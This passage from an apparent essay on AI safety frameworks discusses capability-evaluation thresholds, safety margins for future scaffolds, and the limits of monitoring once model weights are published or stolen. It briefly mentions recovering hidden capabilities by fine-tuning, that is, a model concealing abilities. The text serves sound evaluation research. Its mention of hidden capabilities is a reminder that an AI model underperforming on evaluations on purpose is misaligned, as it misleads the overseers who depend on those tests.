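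Tests that use today's best methods don't cover next year's methods, so some developers also leave a margin. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a model as having reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Another developer says it may test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alert, if progress suggests its "safety buffer" has become too small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that developer 25% for its handling of later improvements, because the developer doesn't explain which improvements or forecasts the buffer allows for.

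Critics can object that no margin of this kind has a sound basis. A model that completes a task in 0.5% of attempts is far below a 10% threshold, but repeated attempts can still make it dangerous if its user can recognise a success. A developer would have to know how many attempts people will be able to afford to choose the right threshold. Margins based on past gains also assume that future components will resemble earlier ones, and those gains have ranged from zero to more than 50 points. Greenblatt and colleagues note that recovering hidden capabilities by fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what tools or agent scaffolds will add.

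The objection seems right about precise margins, but it matters less when a model is very far from dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, accepts that danger from later scaffolds is difficult to rule out, and concludes that a developer who relies on a model's inability must show a large margin. As models improve, fewer of them will have one. Davidson and colleagues add that developers can manage with a smaller margin if they monitor how customers use a model and step in when its abilities grow. This works only while the developer controls access, so it fails once someone has published or stolen the weights.

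An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by supplying a component in a better form than anyone can yet build. For the pump agent, a person could do every calculation correctly and put the results in the prompt. If the score rose only from 70% to 72%, a better interpreter would add little. *lmgame-Bench* did something similar for vision by supplying exact descriptions of the Sokoban board. But such a test gives an upper bound only for the component that the evaluator replaces, and a future scaffold may contain a component that nobody thought to test.
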